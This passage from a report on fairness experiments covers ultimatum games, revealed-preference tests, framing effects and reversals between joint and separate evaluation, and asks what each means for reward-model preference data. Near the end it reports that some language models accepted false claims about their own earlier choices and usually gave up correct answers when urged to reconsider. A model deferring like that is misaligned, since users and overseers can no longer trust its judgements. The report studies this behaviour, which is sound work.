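The main results, 19% and 14%, are shares of only those loops in which the method could identify every preference. Multiplying the rows gives confirmed cycles in roughly 4% of all loops in one experiment and 6% to 8% in the other. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treat the confirmed cycles as a minimum, because the method leaves the remaining loops unclassified. But participants repeated each choice under the same conditions only 12 times in one experiment and 20 in the other, so the estimates of how their response times vary are uncertain.

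A simpler check also suggests that most cycles did not come from near-indifference. In a later version of *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) call a decision fast if the person's average time for it is below their own median. Cycles that come from near-indifference should include some slow decisions, but 54% of the majority cycles in one experiment and 90% in the other contained only fast ones.

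The most common confirmed cycles support Tversky's idea that small differences don't simply add up. One involves a 9/24 chance of $22.89, a 10/24 chance of $21.62 and an 11/24 chance of $20.35. Participants with this cycle gave up $1.27 of the prize for an extra 1/24 chance of winning when they compared neighbouring gambles, but preferred the larger prize when they compared the first gamble with the last. This cycle appeared in 28 of the 48 cases where the method identified all three preferences. In the other experiment, a common cycle ran the other way, as Tversky would have predicted. People chose the larger prize when the difference between gambles was small and the better chance of winning when it was large. People seem to discount small differences, sometimes in the prize and sometimes in the chance of winning.

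Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite studies that also found nontransitive choices outside gambles, between payments on different dates and between products such as flights, sound systems and software packages. Like these options, divisions of money have several features, so there's no obvious reason why choices between them should be free of cycles. But researchers often design their gambles to produce cycles, whereas the answers in AI training data are responses to ordinary requests, so cycles could be less common in that data.

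### Consistency in sharing money

In *Giving According to GARP*, the economists Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous student. In one decision, each token was worth three points to the person dividing them and one point to the other student. In another, the values were reversed. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the researchers carried out one of each student's decisions.

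One test assumes that a person likes the division they choose at least as much as any other they could have made. Suppose a student has 40 tokens, worth three points each if kept and one each if passed to someone else. The student keeps 5 and passes 35, which gives them 15 points and the other person 35. When tokens are instead worth one point if kept and three if passed, the student keeps 35 and passes 5, which gives them 35 points and the other person 15. Each time, the student could have produced the other result and had tokens left over, so no score that increases with both people's payoffs can explain both choices.

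The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out contradictions like this, including those in longer chains of choices. If someone's choices satisfy GARP, then some well-behaved utility function could have produced them. Such a function gives each pair of payoffs one score, so testing for GARP helps show whether a single score can represent the person's choices.

Of the 176 students, 158 had no violations. Another 15 had violations so small that tiny changes to their choices or budgets would have removed them, which leaves three with serious violations. Andreoni and Miller therefore state that over 98% of the students made choices consistent with a utility function. The test was reasonably demanding, because students who chose at random would have violated the axioms 78% of the time in the version with eight decisions and 95% of the time in the version with eleven.

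However, the design leaves little room for the kind of cycle that might occur between the equal, need and effort splits. Only two amounts vary, the student's own payoff and the other person's, so any longer cycle of choices from straight budget lines must also include a direct contradiction between two choices. All 18 students with violations had at least one such contradiction. The experiment therefore shows that students rarely contradicted themselves when trading their own money against someone else's, but not what happens when a third consideration, such as privacy or past effort, matters in some comparisons but not others.

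The students also differed greatly. When Andreoni and Miller matched each student to the closest of three simple rules, 47% were mainly selfish, 30% mainly wanted equal payoffs, and 22% mainly wanted the largest total payoff. One score could represent almost any individual student's choices, but different students would have different scores.

For *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) showed 76 Berkeley students 50 graphs each. Each graph showed a different set of possible payoffs for the student and someone else, and the student clicked on the division they wanted. This gave them many more opportunities to contradict themselves than Andreoni and Miller's students had. Most of the Berkeley students still came close enough to satisfying GARP for the researchers to ignore the violations when estimating utility functions.

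In both experiments, a student who always keeps everything passes the test perfectly. About 23% of Andreoni and Miller's students and 26% of Fisman and colleagues' did this, and we can't tell from their choices how they would judge fairness. Even the generous students had their own money at stake, whereas a rater who compares bonus splits for Dana and Luis usually gains nothing from either answer.

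### Rankings with two peaks

A person's favourite division doesn't show how they rank the others. Levati, Nicholas and Rai (2011), in *Testing the Framework of Other-Regarding Preferences*, asked 480 students to rank five ways of dividing money between themselves and another person. In the basic version, the student had €20 and could give away €0, €2, €4, €7 or €9. The researchers then drew one option to pay out, and options the student had ranked higher were more likely to be drawn.

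Standard theories of generosity predict a ranking with a single peak, meaning that the student has a favourite amount to give and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. Someone whose favourite is €4 should rank €2 above €0, and €7 above €9. But a person might most like to give half and otherwise prefer to keep everything, in which case the ranking has two peaks, one at half and one at €0.

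Overall, 75% of the students gave rankings that fit the theories. The figure was between 79% and 81% in four versions of the experiment, but only 54% in a version that included an exactly equal split. That version differed from another only in offering €10 each instead of €11 for the student and €9 for the other person. Selfish students were also more likely to fit the standard theories than students who disliked having less than the other person or who gave generously, even though the theories are meant to explain generosity.

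A single score can represent any of these rankings, because a ranking can't contain a cycle. For example, a reward model could give its highest score to an equal split, its second highest to keeping everything, and lower scores to the amounts in between. But the rankings conflict with the assumption that scores change smoothly as the division becomes more or less generous. This matters when developers use comparisons of a few divisions to predict judgements of others, since the score for an exactly equal split may be a poor guide to the score for a slightly unequal one.

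### Why these tests leave reciprocity open

These experiments on sharing didn't ask an uninvolved rater which of two divisions was fairer, and they didn't repeat pairs, which Birnbaum's method requires. A direct test could ask raters to compare the equal, need and effort splits in pairs, with each pair shown twice per session over many sessions. Researchers would also need to tell raters what each worker had done, because a rater who cares about reciprocity may reverse a judgement when those facts change.

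Andreoni and Miller deliberately designed their experiment so that the students were anonymous and the recipient had done nothing to help or harm the person dividing the tokens. They describe the experiment as a first step and suggest a more general model for later work, in which a person's preferences are consistent within any one setting but shift when features of the setting change, including other people's intentions.

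Three of the five versions of Levati and colleagues' experiment involved an earlier act. Another student could either end the game, taking €5 and leaving the person who ranks the divisions with nothing, or trust that person to divide a larger sum. Ending the game left nothing to divide, so every ranking was a response to the same act of trust, and the researchers couldn't compare it with a response to unkind treatment. Comparing these versions with the other two doesn't show whether the earlier act changed which divisions people preferred either, because the researchers were interested only in how many rankings had a single peak.

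Suppose the student who passed 35 tokens in one decision and 5 in the other had been dealing with two people, one who had helped the student earlier and one who had refused. The choices contradict each other if the researcher looks only at the tokens, but the student may have consistent preferences towards each person. To test this, a researcher has to keep the possible payoffs the same and change only what the other person did.

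## Experiments in which fairness depends on intentions and alternatives

The ultimatum game lets researchers keep the payoffs fixed and change only what the other person did. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder. Each gets the suggested amount if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. A responder who cared only about money would accept any amount above zero. *Does a second offer that becomes irrelevant affect fairness perceptions* (Voslinsky, Lahav and Azar, 2021) reports that proposers in earlier experiments offered 30–40% of the money on average, and that responders often rejected offers below about 20%.

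### The same offer with different alternatives

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, allowed the proposer only two divisions. One was always 8/2, meaning 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The other was 5/5, 2/8 or 10/0, depending on the game. In a fourth game it was also 8/2, so the proposer had no real choice. Responders rejected the same 8/2 offer at systematically different rates depending on the other division.

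Radke, Güroğlu and de Bruijn (2012), in *There's Something about a Fair Split*, used the same four alternatives with 50 participants. Each participant played 128 rounds as the responder, 80 of them with an 8/2 offer. Participants believed the offers involved real people who would be paid according to their answers, but a computer generated every offer.

| The proposer's other option | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
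|---|---|
| 5/5 | 47.3% |
| 2/8 | 39.3% |
| 8/2 (no real choice) | 22.3% |
| 10/0 | 18.6% |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance, but the other differences are statistically significant. Earlier studies with these games also found the most rejections when the alternative was 5/5 and the fewest when it was 10/0 or 8/2.

Accepting or rejecting an offer is a pairwise comparison. A responder who receives an 8/2 offer chooses between 8/2 and 0/0, whatever else the proposer could have offered. In this experiment, people chose 8/2 over 0/0 about 53% of the time when the proposer had passed over 5/5, and 81% of the time when the proposer had passed over 10/0. Only the proposer's alternative differed between the two cases.

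A responder may accept an 8/2 offer they consider unfair, because rejecting it costs them 2 coins. Responders had nothing to lose by rejecting a 10/0 offer, and they rejected it 87% of the time. An uninvolved rater, who also loses nothing by objecting, might therefore object to 8/2 more often than responders rejected it.

### Why payoffs alone predict no change

A well-known model of fairness, which Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed in the 1990s, assumes that people dislike unequal payoffs. For two people, the utility of a division to someone who gets x while the other person gets y is

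U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here α measures how much the person dislikes having less than the other person, and β how much they dislike having more. The responder values 8/2 at 2 − 6α and 0/0 at 0, so they accept the offer if α is below 1/3 and reject it if α is above 1/3. For example, a responder with α = 0.2 values the offer at 0.8 and accepts it, while one with α = 0.5 values it at −1 and rejects it.

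The formula includes the two payoffs but not the proposer's other option, so it predicts that the same people will reject 8/2 in all four games. Allowing for random mistakes doesn't change this prediction, since the probability of rejection depends on the utility difference, which is 2 − 6α in every game.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher conclude that no model based only on preferences over payoffs can fully explain why people punish unkind offers. But such models may explain some of the punishment. In the replication, responders still rejected 22% of 8/2 offers when the proposer had no alternative, and a dislike of inequality would account for those rejections.

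### How people judge kindness

Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, asked 111 students in Zurich to imagine that someone was dividing 10 Swiss francs with them. The students rated possible divisions from −100 for the most unkind to +100 for the most kind. The researchers changed which divisions the other person could choose from, with these results for 8/2:

| Divisions the other person could choose | Average rating of 8/2 |
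|---|---|
| Any division in whole francs | −71.9 |
| 8/2, 5/5 or 2/8 | −70.6 |
| 8/2 or 2/8 | −47.7 |
| 8/2 only | −31.5 |
| 8/2, 9/1 or 10/0 | −9.1 |

The students judged 8/2 most harshly when the other person could have chosen an equal split. They were more forgiving when the only option that was better for the students would have left the other person with just 2 francs. They judged 8/2 least harshly when it was the most generous of several options.

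The students also rated the generous 2/8 division higher when the other person could have chosen any division (+62.0) than when that person had no choice (+41.1).

When any division was possible, the average kindness rating was −23.2 for 6/4 and +29.4 for 5/5, so ratings changed from unkind to kind somewhere between those two divisions. Pairwise comparisons have no zero point, so they couldn't have shown where that change occurred.

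### Adding kindness to the formula

Reciprocity models add a term for kindness to the responder's utility. Rabin published the first in 1993, and Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger later adapted it to games in which people act in turn. Hinz and Nicklisch (2015), in *Reciprocity Models Revisited*, compare that version with Falk and Fischbacher's model. In the small ultimatum games, both models have the form

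U = own payoff + w × kindness × change in the proposer's payoff

The weight w measures how much the responder cares about reciprocity. If the responder accepts 8/2, the proposer gets the expected 8, so the change is 0 and the offer is worth 2 to the responder. If the responder rejects it, the change is −8. When the offer was unkind, kindness is also negative, so their product is positive and the responder gains from rejecting.

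The models differ in how they measure kindness. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger define it as the amount the responder was offered minus the midpoint between the lowest and highest amounts the proposer could have given. The midpoint leaves out options that are worse for one person and no better for the other. If the alternative was 5/5, the midpoint between 2 and 5 is 3.5, so an offer of 2 has a kindness of −1.5. Rejecting is worth w × (−1.5) × (−8) = 12w, and the responder gives up 2 by rejecting, so the responder rejects if w is above 1/6.

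Falk and Fischbacher instead multiply the payoff gap by an intention factor between 0 and 1:

kindness = intention factor × (responder's payoff − proposer's payoff)

For 8/2 the gap is always −6. The intention factor depends on what else the proposer could have done:

- It is 1 if another option would have given the responder more without leaving the proposer with less than the responder.
- If every option that is better for the responder would have left the proposer behind, the factor is 1 minus the responder's lead under that option divided by the proposer's lead under the actual offer. It can't fall below a personal minimum, ε.
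- It is ε if no option would have given the responder more.

The parameter ε measures how much someone objects to an unequal result that nobody could have avoided. Suppose a responder has w = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. If the alternative was 5/5, rejecting is worth 0.1 × (−6) × (−8) = 4.8, which is more than the 2 from accepting, so the responder rejects the offer. If the proposer had no choice, rejecting is worth 0.3 times as much, or 1.44, so the responder accepts.

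The two models give different predictions for the four games in the replication:

| Other option | Kindness (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger) | Kindness (Falk and Fischbacher) | Observed rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | −1.5 | −6 | 47.3% |
| 2/8 | −3 | −6ε | 39.3% |
| 8/2 | 0 | −6ε | 22.3% |
| 10/0 | +1 | −6ε | 18.6% |

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model wrongly predicts the most rejections when the alternative is 2/8. It also predicts no rejections in the bottom two games, because it doesn't count the offer as unkind there. Falk and Fischbacher's model correctly predicts the most rejections in the 5/5 game and allows for some rejections in every game. But it treats a 2/8 alternative the same as no alternative, although responders rejected the offer far more often in the 2/8 game. The students in Zurich also rated these two cases differently, at −47.7 and −31.5.

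### Twelve menus

Hinz and Nicklisch tested the two models more thoroughly in an online experiment with 496 students at the University of Hamburg, 69 as proposers and 427 as responders. Each responder played 12 games in random order and decided in advance whether to accept each possible offer. The researchers paid one in ten pairs according to their choices in one game.

In seven games the proposer had two options. The table lists them by how often responders rejected 8/2.

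| Other option | Intention factor for 8/2 | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9/1 | ε | 32% |
| 8/2 | ε | 35% |
| 3/7 | 1/3, or ε if larger | 48% |
| 3/4 | 5/6, or ε if larger | 49% |
| 4/3 | 1 | 54% |
| 7/3 | 1 | 55% |
| 5/5 | 1 | 57% |

These results broadly follow the intention factor. Responders rejected 8/2 about as often when the proposer could have given them 3 as when the proposer could have given them 5, as long as neither alternative would have left the proposer behind. They rejected it less often when a better offer would have put the proposer behind, but how far behind made no detectable difference. They treated proposers who turned down 3 for themselves and 7 for the responder like proposers who turned down 3 for themselves and 4 for the responder.

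Individual responders also changed their decisions. Of the 267 people who accepted both options in the game where each was 8/2, 71 rejected 8/2 when the alternative was 3/7. This result fits Andreoni and Miller's suggestion that preferences may be consistent within one setting but shift between settings. However, some of those changes could be mistakes, since responders answered only once per game.

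In the other five games, the proposer had four options. All five games included an option that made the intention factor 1, so Falk and Fischbacher's model predicts the same rejection rate in each.

| Other three options | Options worse for the responder than 8/2 | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10/0, 9/1, 6/4 | 2 | 48% |
| 10/0, 9/1, 5/5 | 2 | 50% |
| 9/1, 7/3, 6/4 | 1 | 59% |
| 9/1, 7/3, 5/5 | 1 | 61% |
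| 7/3, 6/4, 5/5 | 0 | 62% |

Responders were more lenient when 8/2 was the second-best of the four options for them than when it was the worst or second-worst. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's midpoint doesn't explain the pattern either, because by that measure 8/2 is equally unkind in the second and third rows, but the rejection rates are 50% and 59%. Hinz and Nicklisch suggest combining the models, so that the whole menu determines how intentional an offer seems and the payoff gap determines how unkind it is.

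Options the proposer passed over can affect how often responders reject an offer, even if those options were worse for the responder. When the only alternative was 5/5, 57% of responders rejected an 8/2 offer. Adding 10/0 and 9/1 to the menu reduced this to 50%. A record that listed only the fairest alternative would not show this effect.

### Intention or disappointment

A better alternative could make people reject an 8/2 offer because they resent the proposer's choice, or simply because they are disappointed at getting 2 when they could have had 5. Radke and colleagues separated these explanations by telling participants, in half the rounds, that a computer had picked the offer. The proposer in those rounds was still supposedly a person who would gain or lose from the responder's answer.

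When the alternative was 5/5, participants rejected 8/2 offers 52.0% of the time if they thought the proposer had chosen the offer and 42.5% of the time if they thought the computer had. With the other three alternatives, it made no significant difference who they thought had chosen. The main figures given earlier for this experiment combine both kinds of round.

Intention matters, but it explains only part of the effect. Even when the computer chose, participants rejected 8/2 much more often if the alternative was 5/5 than if there was no real alternative. If only intentions mattered, the rates would be equal, since the proposer had no control in either case. Participants may have compared their 2 coins with the 5 they could have received. They also switched repeatedly between the two kinds of round, so some may have carried a habit from one to the other.

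Falk and Fischbacher describe an earlier experiment with a similar result. People rewarded kind acts and punished unkind ones strongly when the other person had chosen the act. They responded less when a random process had determined it, but some people still rewarded or punished it.

Voslinsky and colleagues separated intention from disappointment in another way. In their version of the game, the proposer makes two sealed offers out of 100 coins. The responder picks one without seeing either, then both are revealed. The responder can accept or reject only the offer they picked, but the other still shows what the proposer was willing to give. The researchers asked 203 students in Israel to make hypothetical choices as the responder and to rate the proposer's fairness from 1 to 7.

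The students rated an offer of 20 coins at 1.95 in the ordinary game. In the new game, they rated the same offer at 2.16 if the other offer was 30, 3.28 if it was 50, and 3.66 if it was 60. This rise suggests that students gave the proposer credit for the offer they could no longer accept, since disappointment at narrowly missing a much better offer would have lowered the ratings. Most students were also more willing to accept an offer when the other one was higher.

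However, the students' ratings also depended on the outcome. A proposer who offers 20 and 40 has done the same thing whichever offer the responder picks. The students rated this proposer at 3.34 when they had picked the 40 and 2.62 when they had picked the 20. On average, ten extra coins raised the rating by about 0.8 if they were in the offer the students picked and by about 0.5 if they were in the other offer. Voslinsky and colleagues consider the difference a bias, because the proposer didn't control which offer the responder would pick.

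The other option can therefore make an offer look worse or better, depending on whether the proposer passed it over or also offered it. In the small ultimatum games, an 8/2 offer looked worse because the proposer had passed over 5/5. In the sealed-offer game, an offer of 20 coins looked better because the proposer had also made an offer of 50. A dataset that recorded both cases as "received 20%, other option 50%" would mix opposite judgements.

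### What a reward model would learn

Suppose a developer turns the decisions in the replication into training records, where the prompt describes an 8/2 offer and the two possible answers are "accept" and "reject". If the four alternatives are equally common and the prompt gives only the payoffs, the reward model learns to predict a rejection rate of 31.9% whichever alternative was available. A general pairwise model would learn the same average from these prompts.

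If the prompt includes the proposer's other option, one score per answer can reproduce all four rates:

| Other option | Observed rejections | Prediction from payoffs alone | Score of "accept" minus score of "reject", with the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 47.3% | 31.9% | 0.11 |
| 2/8 | 39.3% | 31.9% | 0.43 |
| 8/2 | 22.3% | 31.9% | 1.25 |
| 10/0 | 18.6% | 31.9% | 1.48 |

A developer could easily overlook this improvement. In all four games, most people accepted 8/2, so both reward models always predict "accept" and are right 68% of the time. The average log loss improves only from 0.626 to 0.593. A developer who checked only accuracy might conclude that the menu was irrelevant and leave it out to save space.

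The effect on accuracy is larger in Hinz and Nicklisch's data because the majority choice changes between games. Across all 12 games, responders rejected the 8/2 offer 51% of the time. A reward model given only the payoffs would predict an almost even split in every game, although the rejection rate ranged from 32% to 62%. Giving the model the menu as well would raise the highest achievable accuracy from 51% to 57%. Much of the remaining error would come from disagreement between responders given the same menu.

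A reward model can match judgements about a few known menus more easily than it can predict judgements about new ones. There are 11 ways to divide 10 coins in whole numbers, so 1,024 menus contain 8/2. With sums of money in dollars, or options that differ in other ways, developers could collect data on only a tiny fraction of the possible menus. The reward model would have to learn a rule that covers the rest, and the experiment with 12 menus shows that a rule that works for two options can fail for four.

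Developers could give the reward model a measure such as the intention factor instead of the full menu. This would need fewer examples, but the model would inherit the measure's mistakes. With only the intention factor to distinguish the menus, it couldn't have learned that people judged 8/2 differently in the five games with four options. Recording the full menu lets developers test several rules later.

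### What the data need to record

In the bonus example, suppose raters judge whether it was fair for the manager to give Dana $700 and Luis $300. A record of the amounts alone would leave out the alternatives, like a record of 8/2 without the other option. The prompt should list every split the manager could have made, including those worse for Luis. It should also show which splits she decided against and which she proposed but couldn't carry out. If she proposed $500 each and the company's owner refused, a rater may give her credit for trying, as the students did in the sealed-offer game.

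As Sen's point about the process of choice suggests, the prompt also needs to specify whether the manager chose the split, payroll software assigned it or the workers drew lots. *Procedural Justice in Simple Bargaining Games* (Shor, 2009) cites research in which people found the unequal result of a fair lottery roughly as acceptable as a fair outcome.

It may also matter whether Luis could object. In one of Shor's experiments, proposers could either impose a division of $10 or give the other person the power to reject it. Of 54 online proposers, 33 gave the other person that power, as did 26 of 52 students. The final payments wouldn't show that the proposer had made this choice.

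As with the current decision, the history should include what each person could have done as well as what they did. A note that Luis refused to cover Dana's shifts doesn't show whether he could have covered them. If he was in hospital that week, he had no better option, and in Falk and Fischbacher's model the intention factor for his refusal would fall to ε. If he was free and had promised to help, a rater might consider his refusal unkind and be more willing to accept the $300.

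The preference data should also include what each person knew. Reciprocity models calculate kindness from beliefs about what the other person expected to happen, which is simple in the laboratory games because every player knows the payoffs. In an office, the manager might not have known that the payroll system allowed an equal split. She would still have had that option, but she could hardly have meant to deny it to Luis.

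### Where intentions remain ambiguous

Even a complete menu may not reveal why someone chose an option. A proposer who picks 8/2 over 3/7 may be greedy or may just not want to get less than the other person. In the Hamburg experiment, 61% of proposers picked 8/2 over 3/7, but only 25% picked it over 5/5, so the first choice is weaker evidence of greed. A responder who doesn't know how common that choice is might judge it more harshly.

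Generous offers are ambiguous as well. A proposer might offer 5/5 because it seems fair or because the responder could reject anything less. Voslinsky and colleagues cite several studies in which proposers offered less when the responder didn't know how much money there was to divide. This suggests that some apparently fair offers are partly strategic. If the manager gives Luis an equal share because he has threatened to resign, the split and the menu could be the same as if she had wanted to be fair.

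The person who writes the prompt may also have a reason to describe the options selectively. A manager who wants the assistant to call her decision fair could leave out the equal split, or add harsher splits that she never seriously considered. The Hamburg results suggest that adding harsher options would make people more lenient, and a reward model trained on such judgements could learn to do the same. It could not check whether the options were real.

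When the motive is unclear, raters have to guess it, and two raters who agree about fairness may guess differently. One assumes that the manager wanted to reward Dana's work and accepts the $700, while the other assumes favouritism and objects. Their comparisons look like a disagreement about fairness. To find the source of the disagreement, developers could ask each rater what motive they assumed, or state the motive in the prompt and check whether the two raters still disagree.

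## Experiments on wording and on how raters are asked

Even when a prompt states the available options, the history and the motive, the wording of these details can affect a rater's judgement. So can the form of the question, such as whether the rater judges one option alone or chooses between two.

### Pay cuts, small raises and lost bonuses

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, surveyed randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone. Respondents heard about a company's decision and rated it completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. Each case had two versions, and each respondent heard only one of them, so nobody could compare the two.

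In one case, a company makes a small profit in a town with high unemployment, where many people would like to work for it. In one version there is no inflation and the company cuts pay by 7%. In the other, inflation is 12% and the company raises pay by 5%. A year's pay then buys about 6% less (1.05/1.12 ≈ 0.94), so workers lose nearly as much as they would from the cut. But 62% of respondents considered the cut unfair, compared with only 22% for the raise.

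Two other cases gave similar results, with about 100 to 130 people hearing each version:

| One version | Unfair | Other version | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% pay cut, no inflation | 62% | 5% raise, 12% inflation | 22% |
| 10% wage cut | 61% | Loss of a yearly 10% bonus | 20% |
| Car dealer charges $200 above list price | 71% | Dealer ends a $200 discount from list price | 42% |

Kahneman and colleagues explain that people judge a change against a reference point, usually the current wage or price, so a pay cut counts as a loss but a raise below inflation counts as a gain, even though both lower real pay. They describe such differences as framing effects, in which "form appears to overwhelm substance".

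The versions differ slightly in substance, though. A worker with fixed loan payments can meet them more easily after a 5% raise than after a 7% cut. An employer who cuts a wage may be breaking an agreement, while one who withholds a bonus may not be. Some respondents might therefore judge the versions differently even after hearing both. The surveys can't show how many would, because each person heard only one.

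### Judging one settlement or choosing between two

The number of options raters see can matter as much as the wording. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*, found that people care more about how their payoff compares with someone else's when they judge one outcome on its own than when they choose between several.

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which participants imagined a dispute with a neighbour over the vacant lot between their houses. One possible settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When participants saw both settlements together, 75% judged the unequal one more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. If both figures hold for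 the same group, at least 46% of its members would reverse their verdict (75% + 71% − 100%).

This result matters more for preference data than the wage-cut question does, because a pairwise comparison always shows two options together. A reward model trained on these choices would score the unequal settlement about 1.1 higher than the equal one, and an assistant that followed the scores would propose it. But the user would usually see that proposal alone, and most people in the experiment preferred the equal split when they judged the settlements one at a time. A general pairwise model would reproduce the same 75% preference for the unequal settlement. The choices contain no cycle and the scores fit them exactly, so the developer could not tell from the dataset that separate ratings favour the equal split.

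Hsee and colleagues suggest that the reversal occurs because some features are hard to judge without a comparison. People can't easily tell whether $600 is a good settlement, but they can see at once whether two payments are equal. Showing another settlement makes the amount of money easier to judge, so people give it more weight.

They tested this idea on 202 students with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had little sound distortion (0.003%), while the other held 20 discs and had more (0.01%). Most people know whether 5 discs is a lot, but not whether 0.01% distortion is bad. Some students also learned that distortion in most players ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%. The table shows the average price they would pay:

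| | 5 discs, less distortion | 20 discs, more distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Both players shown | $228 | $204 |
| One player shown | $212 | $256 |
| Both shown, with the usual range | $222 | $186 |
| One shown, with the usual range | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared once students knew the usual range. All the students answered with a price, so the form of the answer can't explain the reversal. The form of the answer might explain part of the neighbours' result, because people made a choice in one condition and gave ratings in the other.

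A rival explanation for choices that involve fairness is that people may want equal treatment but think they should take the larger payment, and rating one settlement at a time leaves them freer to follow what they want. Hsee and colleagues regard this as possible and call for more research. One test would be to tell participants what such disputes usually settle for. If the reversal remained, the difficulty of judging $600 alone would be a poor explanation for it.

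It isn't obvious which verdict developers should trust. In another experiment, students who saw one set of dishes alone offered more for 24 intact dishes than for a set with the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. When they saw both sets, they offered more for the larger one, so the comparison corrected a mistake. Comparing the settlements may also help people see that the equal split gives the participant $100 less and the neighbour $300 less than the unequal one, which is hard to notice when each settlement appears alone.

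But the comparison may just have made participants think more about their own money. A rater who judges Dana's and Luis's bonuses has no money at stake, so these experiments don't show that the same reversal would occur in that rater's judgements. Researchers could test this by asking uninvolved raters both to choose between splits and to rate each split separately.

### Accepting a share or swapping it

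Asking people whether a share is acceptable can also give different results from asking whether they would exchange it for someone else's. Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, tested this on 150 workers from the online platform Mechanical Turk. Participants imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and the researchers told them how much each item was worth to them. They assigned 30 people to each of five treatments:

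| Treatment | Other pirates' shares | Other pirates' valuations | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden | Hidden | Is your share acceptable? |
| 2 | Shown | Hidden | Is your share acceptable? |
| 3 | Shown | Hidden | Keep your share or swap? |
| 4 | Shown | Shown | Is your share acceptable? |
| 5 | Shown | Shown | Keep your share or swap? |

Hosseini and colleagues counted participants as finding their share fair if they accepted it or declined to swap it. By this measure, participants found their shares fair more often when they could see the other shares (treatment 2 compared with 1), when they couldn't see how others valued the items (2 compared with 4), and when the question was about acceptability rather than swapping. These differences were statistically significant. When participants could swap, they also seemed to find their shares fair more often if others' valuations were hidden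 (3 compared with 5), but that difference wasn't significant.

The question also affected whether one standard of fairness seemed better than another. A division is proportional if each of the four people values their own share at at least a quarter of the total. It is envy-free if nobody values another person's share more than their own. Someone who values their own share at 30% of the total and another person's at 40% has a proportional share but would gain by swapping. When people could swap, they treated envy-free divisions as fairer than proportional ones. When they said only whether their share was acceptable, the difference wasn't significant.

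The offer to swap may measure greed as well as fairness. In treatment 3, participants took 85% of their opportunities to gain from a swap. In treatment 5, where participants could see what the other pirate would lose, they took 72% of the swaps that helped them and harmed the other pirate. All participants received $1 whatever they chose, so the gains were hypothetical. Each person answered ten scenarios, so the study's 1,500 answers provide less evidence than 1,500 independent answers would.

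### How past offers change what seems fair

Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people can come to accept terms they first considered unfair, because those terms become the new reference point. In *What Makes a Price Fair?*, Herz and Taubinsky (2018) tested the effect of past experience in three experiments with 444 participants in total.

In the main experiment, participants first played 15 rounds in one of two markets, where proposers offered responders a share of 100 chips. In one market, two proposers competed for one responder, which pushed offers up. In the other, two responders competed for one proposer's offer, so proposers kept most of the chips. Everyone then played 15 rounds of the ultimatum game in pairs, without competition. Before seeing each offer, responders stated the smallest number of chips they would accept.

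In the first round of the ultimatum game, responders used to generous offers set their minimum acceptable offer 36% higher on average than those used to low ones. About half of this gap remained after 15 rounds. In the other two experiments, participants either switched roles between the two stages or learned the average offers in both markets. From these, Herz and Taubinsky estimate that 50–75% of the effect came from the offers people had seen and the rest from what they had earned.

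Both groups played the ultimatum game with the same rules and possible payoffs, so a record of the game alone would omit the cause of the difference, which was context about the responders rather than the offers. Raters of AI answers might similarly judge a bonus split more harshly after judging a series of generous ones. The experiment doesn't test this, because its responders were deciding about their own money. Developers could check by varying the order of the cases and recording which ones each rater had already seen.

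### Raters who miss a swapped answer

People who compare AI answers may also understand their own choices poorly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online participants to choose the better answer in each of 20 pairs from an Anthropic preference dataset. After some choices, a new page showed only the selected answer and asked why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

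Participants failed to report the change in 182 of the 200 cases, or 91%, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why people link Lucifer with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. The reasons participants gave matched the substituted answer in 21% of cases. In another 35%, they matched the answer the person had originally chosen, so some participants seem to have remembered their choice without noticing or reporting the swap.

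Wu's result is a stronger warning about the reasons people give than about the choices they make. Flanigan and Si proposed using a rater's explanations to identify priorities, but people in this experiment sometimes gave confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The 91% is not an error rate for preference data, because ordinary projects don't swap answers after a choice, and the original click was still available here.

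Using AI systems as raters may not remove the problem. Wu also told 15 language models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When Wu instead described their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

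### How wrong labels weaken a reward model

To measure how much unreliable choices matter, Wu trained reward models on the Anthropic data after reversing some of the labels at random, so that the rejected answer counted as the preferred one. If raters prefer an answer with probability p and a fraction q of the labels are reversed, the answer wins in the data with probability

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

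This moves every percentage towards 50% but doesn't change which answer wins more often until q reaches 50%. The first three columns below show the effect on an answer that raters prefer 90% of the time. The last column shows how much accuracy Wu's smaller reward model lost.

| Labels reversed | Wins in the data | Gap between scores | Accuracy lost in Wu's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | – |
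| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |
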